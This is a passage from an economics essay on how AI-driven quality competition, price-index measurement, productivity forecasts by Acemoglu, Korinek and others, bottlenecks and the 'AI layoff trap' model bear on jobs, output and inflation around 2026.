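|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | +5% | −5% | 450,000 | $5bn |
| Better products, adjusted for quality | +5% | −3.3% | 900,000 | $10bn |
| Better products, not adjusted | 0 | 0 | 900,000 | $10bn |
| A contest that cancels out | 0 if not adjusted | 0 if not adjusted | 900,000 | $10bn |
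| Profit | +5% | 0 | 450,000 | $5bn |

The table measures output at the old prices. In the first and last rows, output grows only once the 500,000 displaced workers have found equally productive jobs. Until then, output is flat and 5 per cent of the workforce is unemployed.

The first row also assumes that people buy no more of the product when its price halves. If the price elasticity of demand were one, unit sales would double, and the sector would employ 900,000 people and spend $10 billion on computing, the same as in the quality race. A forecaster therefore can't tell a quality race from ordinary growth in sales by looking at jobs and computing use.

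### Whether a better product counts as growth

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If a sector's sales stay at $100 billion and its price index stays at 100, its measured real output does not change, however much the product has improved. If statisticians decide that the product is worth 50 per cent more, the index falls to 66.7 and measured real output rises by 50 per cent.

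Added AI features may already be affecting inflation figures. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because sellers have added AI features. Suppose an office program goes from $20 to $25 a month when it gains an AI assistant. A price index that doesn't adjust for quality would record 25 per cent inflation. But if the assistant is worth $5 a month to users, the price of software of the same quality has not risen.

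Even in electronics, where statisticians have long experience of adjusting for quality, many price indexes have little or no research to show that they separate quality changes from inflation. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) cites an estimate by the economist David Byrne that such indexes are used for about half of American investment in electronic equipment, 60 per cent of its consumption and 80 per cent of its production.

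Quality adjustment can also overstate gains, because the method used for televisions values features by what people pay for them. In a contest, each buyer may pay extra for the product that is ahead, even though nobody gains when all the products improve together. The index would then record 5 per cent growth in the fourth row of the table, where the true gain is zero. Measuring computers by the operations they perform has a similar weakness, because it counts all processing power, including what bloated software wastes.

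Some improvements that the price index misses appear elsewhere in the national accounts. If better accounting software saves a builder's office ten hours a week, the builder can put up more houses with the same staff, and statisticians count the houses. If the index misses the improvement in a more spectacular film, statisticians don't count it elsewhere, because the film's buyers are the final customers.

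The American national accounts have no separate line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) explain in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. In a second paper, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026), they call for a constant-quality price index for AI spending. The choice of index would greatly affect estimates of how much AI an industry uses. Zhang and colleagues found that on OpenRouter the price of a fixed standard of model fell by 71 per cent a year, while the average price paid fell by 17 per cent. If an industry's spending on AI models tripled in a year at those rates, its use of AI would have grown tenfold if spending is adjusted for the fixed-standard price, and 3.6-fold if it is adjusted for the average price. Using the fixed-standard price would attribute more of the industry's growth to the AI it bought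 and less to its own productivity.

### Forecasts that add up task savings

The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast multiplies four numbers, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets beside those of later forecasts. Tasks exposed to AI make up 20 per cent of GDP. Firms can profitably use AI for 23 per cent of those, it cuts costs by 27 per cent on average, and labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of the value added:

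0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066.

Total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, therefore rises by 0.66 per cent over ten years. The calculation uses Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in a task raises total output by the saving times the task's share of the economy. For the imaginary sector, that gives 10 per cent × 50 per cent = 5 per cent.

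Aghion and Bunel used the same formula in 2024 with higher inputs and got a result about ten times as large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a 2026 Anthropic working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, uses a similar approach for three scenarios running to 2030. The table converts the paper's savings per task from logarithms to ordinary percentages.

| Forecast | Share of tasks AI can affect | Share of those that use it | Saving per task | Productivity gain |
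|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% in 6 years |

Acemoglu's inputs are now out of date. The 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, and AI agents that can do a day's programming on their own did not exist when he chose it. Yet his estimate had hardly moved by June 2026, when it was about 0.55 per cent over a decade, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (2026). *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (October 2026) highlights a part of his argument that doesn't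 depend on the old inputs. Firms are likely to automate the easiest tasks first, so returns should diminish as AI moves on to harder ones.

The formula has no separate term for better products, so a saving counts the same whether a firm uses it to cut prices or to improve what it sells. That is reasonable if buyers want the improvement at least as much as they would have wanted a lower price. The formula overstates the benefit if competing firms' improvements cancel out, and understates it if AI makes something valuable that nobody could make before. Acemoglu's calculation, for example, leaves out AI's prediction of protein shapes. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* cites 2024 research which found that firms investing in AI grew mainly through product innovation, and that the gains were concentrated in larger firms.

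If firms put 40 per cent of the gain into quality, as American carmakers did before 1940, and statisticians missed all of that quality improvement, Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent would appear in official figures as about 0.40 per cent. The extreme scenario's 13.4 per cent would appear as about 8.0 per cent. That is a large error for anyone judging a forecast against those figures, but it is much smaller than the twentyfold difference between the forecasts.

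### Bottlenecks and full automation

Hulten's theorem works for small savings. For large ones, the result depends on whether cheap output from one sector can make up for a shortage of everything else. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between the imaginary sector and the rest of the economy, and *c* is the cost of the sector's tasks relative to the past, the cost of producing everything becomes

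*P* = [0.9 + 0.1 × *c*^(1 − *σ*)]^(1 / (1 − *σ*)).

Output is multiplied by 1/*P*, leaving aside changes in wages and the supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues set *σ* at 0.5 for tasks across the economy. With that value, halving the sector's costs raises total output by 6.1 per cent. Making its work free raises output by only 23 per cent, because people still need the other nine tenths of what the economy makes.

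Aghion, Jones and Jones built this kind of bottleneck into a model of AI and growth in 2019. When tasks complement each other, the ones that are hardest to improve hold back growth. But their model also allows for a "singularity", in which automated research makes growth accelerate without limit. The more recent model by Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues can't produce that result. In their scenarios AI speeds up thinking, but research still depends on physical tasks such as running experiments, so faster innovation adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030. They expect this to be an underestimate because the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

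A quality race could weaken the bottleneck. In the calculation above, halving the sector's costs reduces its share of spending from 10 to 7.3 per cent, so each further improvement adds less to growth. In a race that keeps spending on the sector at 10 per cent, improvements keep their full weight. If costs halve ten times, output rises by 23 per cent with *σ* at 0.5. With a constant 10 per cent share, it rises by a factor of

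2^(10 × 0.1) = 2,

provided that buyers count each doubling of the work as a doubling of the product. They probably wouldn't do so for long. Nobody will value the thousandth improvement to an animated monster's fur as highly as the first.

Firms in the model of Korinek and colleagues can't race in this way, because they all sell a single final good at cost in a perfectly competitive market. But the model could represent a quality race through another input, the number of new tasks for people that each automated task creates. That number is high if better films need more people to design them, and close to zero if AI designs them too.

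Growth forecasts that assume rapid, full automation are much higher. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI could raise growth to 10 or 15 per cent a year, and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 per cent or more. Moll and Imas (2026) reply in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth only under several conditions, which they think are unlikely to hold together. They consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Even that would make people about twice as rich in 15 years, while growth of 16.6 per cent would make them ten times as rich.

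One of Moll and Imas's conditions is that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. If spending shifts to things AI can't supply, such as land or the company of other people, those things hold back growth however good the automated products become. Quality races make this condition easier to meet by giving buyers reasons to keep spending on automated products. They also make the forecasts depend more on how statisticians measure quality. People who became ten times as rich wouldn't eat ten times as many meals, so most of the growth would have to consist of new and better products. A statistical office that ignored quality could miss most of it. Moll and Imas warn that GDP may not capture all of AI's benefits.

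### If AI supplies the quality

Past quality races created or protected jobs because people did the extra work. Artists made the more elaborate effects shots, game developers spent longer on each character, and tellers staffed the new bank branches. If AI can do the extra work, quality races needn't preserve jobs, because a firm can spend just as much on outdoing its rivals but put more of the money into computing power and employ fewer people.

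The number of jobs lost depends on how easily AI replaces people. Suppose a studio spends $90 of every $100 on people and $10 on AI, and AI then becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same. The table applies the same kind of formula as before to people and AI within the studio, with employment starting at 100.

| Elasticity of substitution between AI and people | Jobs if the studio makes the same product for less | Jobs if it keeps its budget and makes a better product |
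|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93 | 107 |
| 1 | 79 | 100 |
| 2 | 28 | 53 |

In every row, the studio employs more people with the quality race than without it, because it spends the money it could have saved. But with an elasticity of 2, the studio still loses almost half its staff, and AI's share of the budget rises from 10 to 53 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the studio hires more people and AI's share falls to about 3 per cent, because AI is cheap and plentiful but the studio needs people to make use of it.

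The earlier cases looked like the top row. Faster computers could render fur, but somebody had to decide how it should look. The elasticity will probably change as AI improves, though. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, AI is a perfect substitute for people within the tasks it can do, and a complement to them across tasks. When AI learns a new task, it becomes a substitute for the people doing it, where before it complemented their work. The fact that one quality race employed more artists for 30 years is therefore weak evidence that the next one will also employ more.

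One reply is that buyers may value human work for its own sake. Moll and Imas call goods valued this way relational goods, and expect people to keep doing some work because of them. A patient may want a human nurse, and a theatre audience wants human actors. Many players object to AI art in games, which gives studios a commercial reason to keep artists. But buyers can pay extra for human work only if they can recognise it. Most listeners in Deezer's survey couldn't tell which music was made by people, so musicians who rely on this preference will need credible labels or live audiences.

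Human bottlenecks could also protect jobs. Faster coding, for example, creates more work for reviewers, and firms could hire more of them. But AI soon took over much of the reviewing at the company that He and colleagues studied. Bottlenecks probably protect jobs for a while in many occupations, but each one gives rivals a reason to automate it, because the first firm to remove it gains an advantage.

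In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI, but nearly one in five workers in office, professional, sales and management jobs is unemployed. Labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Fewer of those workers would lose their jobs if firms spent the savings from AI on quality improvements made by people. If AI made the improvements instead, the scenario's job losses could occur even with budgets as high as before.

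### When competition leads firms to automate too much

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, competition destroys jobs in a different way. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the wages it saves. Those workers then have less to spend, but most of the lost sales would have gone to the firm's rivals.

Each of *N* identical firms chooses what share of its tasks to automate, *α*. A worker costs *w* and AI costs *c*, so an automated task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Tasks become progressively harder to automate, and the next one costs *kα* to integrate. Displaced workers get back a share *η* of their lost income from new jobs or benefits, and they used to spend a share *λ* of their pay on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore costs the sector

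*ℓ* = *λ* × (1 − *η*) × *w*

in lost sales. A single firm bears only 1/*N* of that, so it automates until *s* − *ℓ*/*N* = *kα*. If the firms agreed to maximise their combined profits, they would stop earlier, when *s* − *ℓ* = *kα*. The difference in the share of tasks automated is

*ℓ* × (1 − 1/*N*) / *k*.

In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30 per cent of a wage, workers spend half their pay in the sector, and they recover 30 per cent of lost income, so *s* is 0.7*w* and *ℓ* is 0.35*w*. If *k* equals *w*, a monopolist automates 35 per cent of tasks, each of four competing firms automates 61 per cent, and firms in a market with very many competitors automate 70 per cent. The competitors would all earn more if they all automated less, but each earns more by automating further, regardless of what the others do.

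Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that neither a universal basic income nor a tax on capital income changes this incentive. Retraining narrows the gap by raising *η*, but only a tax on each automated task removes it completely. With four firms and the values above, the tax would be 26 per cent of a worker's wage.

The result depends heavily on *λ*. Workers in most industries spend far less than half their pay on what their own industry produces. For a sector that makes up a tenth of the economy, *λ* is probably nearer 0.1. Firms in a very competitive market would then automate 70 per cent of tasks when 63 per cent would be best for them jointly, a much smaller mistake than when *λ* is 0.5. The trap is a serious danger only if many industries shed workers at once and those workers struggle to find other jobs. The baseline model also assumes that owners spend nothing in the sector. The paper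 still finds too much automation when it relaxes this assumption, but a government or central bank could support spending if demand fell.

The assumptions about the product are almost the opposite in a quality race. In the trap's baseline model, a task produces the same output whoever does it, so firms can't use the saving to improve the product, and prices fall because customers are poorer. In a quality race, prices hold up because firms spend the saving on attracting customers. If they spend it on people, wages continue, so customers don't lose that income.

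The two mechanisms could also operate together. If rivals spend their savings on AI-made improvements that cancel each other out, workers would lose their wages, as in the trap, and the savings would go to the suppliers of chips, electricity and AI models instead of staying with the firms. Customers would gain nothing from the race, and demand would depend on how much those suppliers spent.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, uses a simpler contest to explain why higher productivity hasn't brought much more leisure. Total revenue and workers' pay are fixed, and each firm can either expand output or cut working hours. Under certain conditions every firm expands, although firms and workers would all be better off if every firm cut hours instead. American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, while annual hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929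 and 2000. But the comparison leaves out buyers, who get more for the same money when firms expand. Many workers also chose higher pay over shorter hours, so competition among firms can't fully explain why hours fell so much less than productivity rose.

### Jobs and prices in 2026

If firms fall into the layoff trap or use AI to compete on quality, we should expect job losses in the work that AI does well. If they rely on people to compete on quality, we should expect employment to hold steady or rise. The evidence so far is mixed, and young workers have fared worst.

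Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford, found in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026). A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians also had more trouble getting jobs that have little to do with AI, so a weak economy may explain part of their difficulty.

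Other research points to small effects overall. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* cites work by Humlum and Vestergaard, who used Danish records and found little change in the pay or hours of workers who adopted chatbots. Carollo and colleagues judge the effects on the American labour market small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers. But Highfill and Samuels found, in the main model of their first paper, that industries using more AI had shifted towards younger and less educated workers.

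Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to layoffs instead. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Such announcements show that some firms are taking the savings from AI as lower payrolls. But they are poor evidence of how much AI contributed, because a company that hired too many people has good reason to blame AI.

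A fall in junior hiring with little change in total employment fits fairly well with a quality race in which AI does the routine work beginners used to do, while experienced staff decide what to make and check the results. But ordinary cost-cutting would produce the same pattern. Telling the two apart requires data on how much the products improved or whether firms' total budgets fell.

Prices offer a better test, because cost-cutting under competition should lower them. Highfill and Samuels compared the quarter of American industries that use AI most with the rest. In 2022 and 2023, prices in the AI-using industries rose by about 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 5.6 per cent in the others. After allowing for earlier trends, they put the difference at about 2 percentage points a year. Labour's share of costs also fell faster in the AI-using industries. Taken at face value, these findings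 are better evidence of lower prices than of a quality race.

The timing makes that reading doubtful. ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, so generative AI can explain very little of that year's difference. Prices were also rising unusually fast in those years, for reasons that affected industries very differently. Highfill and Samuels got broadly similar price results when they grouped industries by their AI use in 2018, which suggests that something else about these industries may have kept their prices down. They don't claim that AI was the cause. In April 2026, David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management thought it unlikely that most companies had made significant savings from the newest models, and even less likely that they had passed those savings on to consumers, according to Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation*.

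AI's clearest effect on prices so far has been to raise them. Data centres need memory chips, electricity and construction workers, and Carollo and colleagues find that the resulting price rises, together with those for software, have been large enough to increase overall inflation. In the layoff trap, by contrast, prices fall because customers can't afford to buy. That may happen later, but in 2026 the economy is short of chips and electricity, not demand.

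*AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) argues that for AI to lower inflation, it has to raise productivity faster than it raises the cost of adopting it. A quality race makes that harder. In the imaginary sector, firms that compete on quality buy $10 billion of computing, twice as much as firms that use AI to make the same products for less, and they don't cut prices. If many industries raced at once while chips and electricity were scarce, prices across the economy could rise even as every task that AI does became cheaper.
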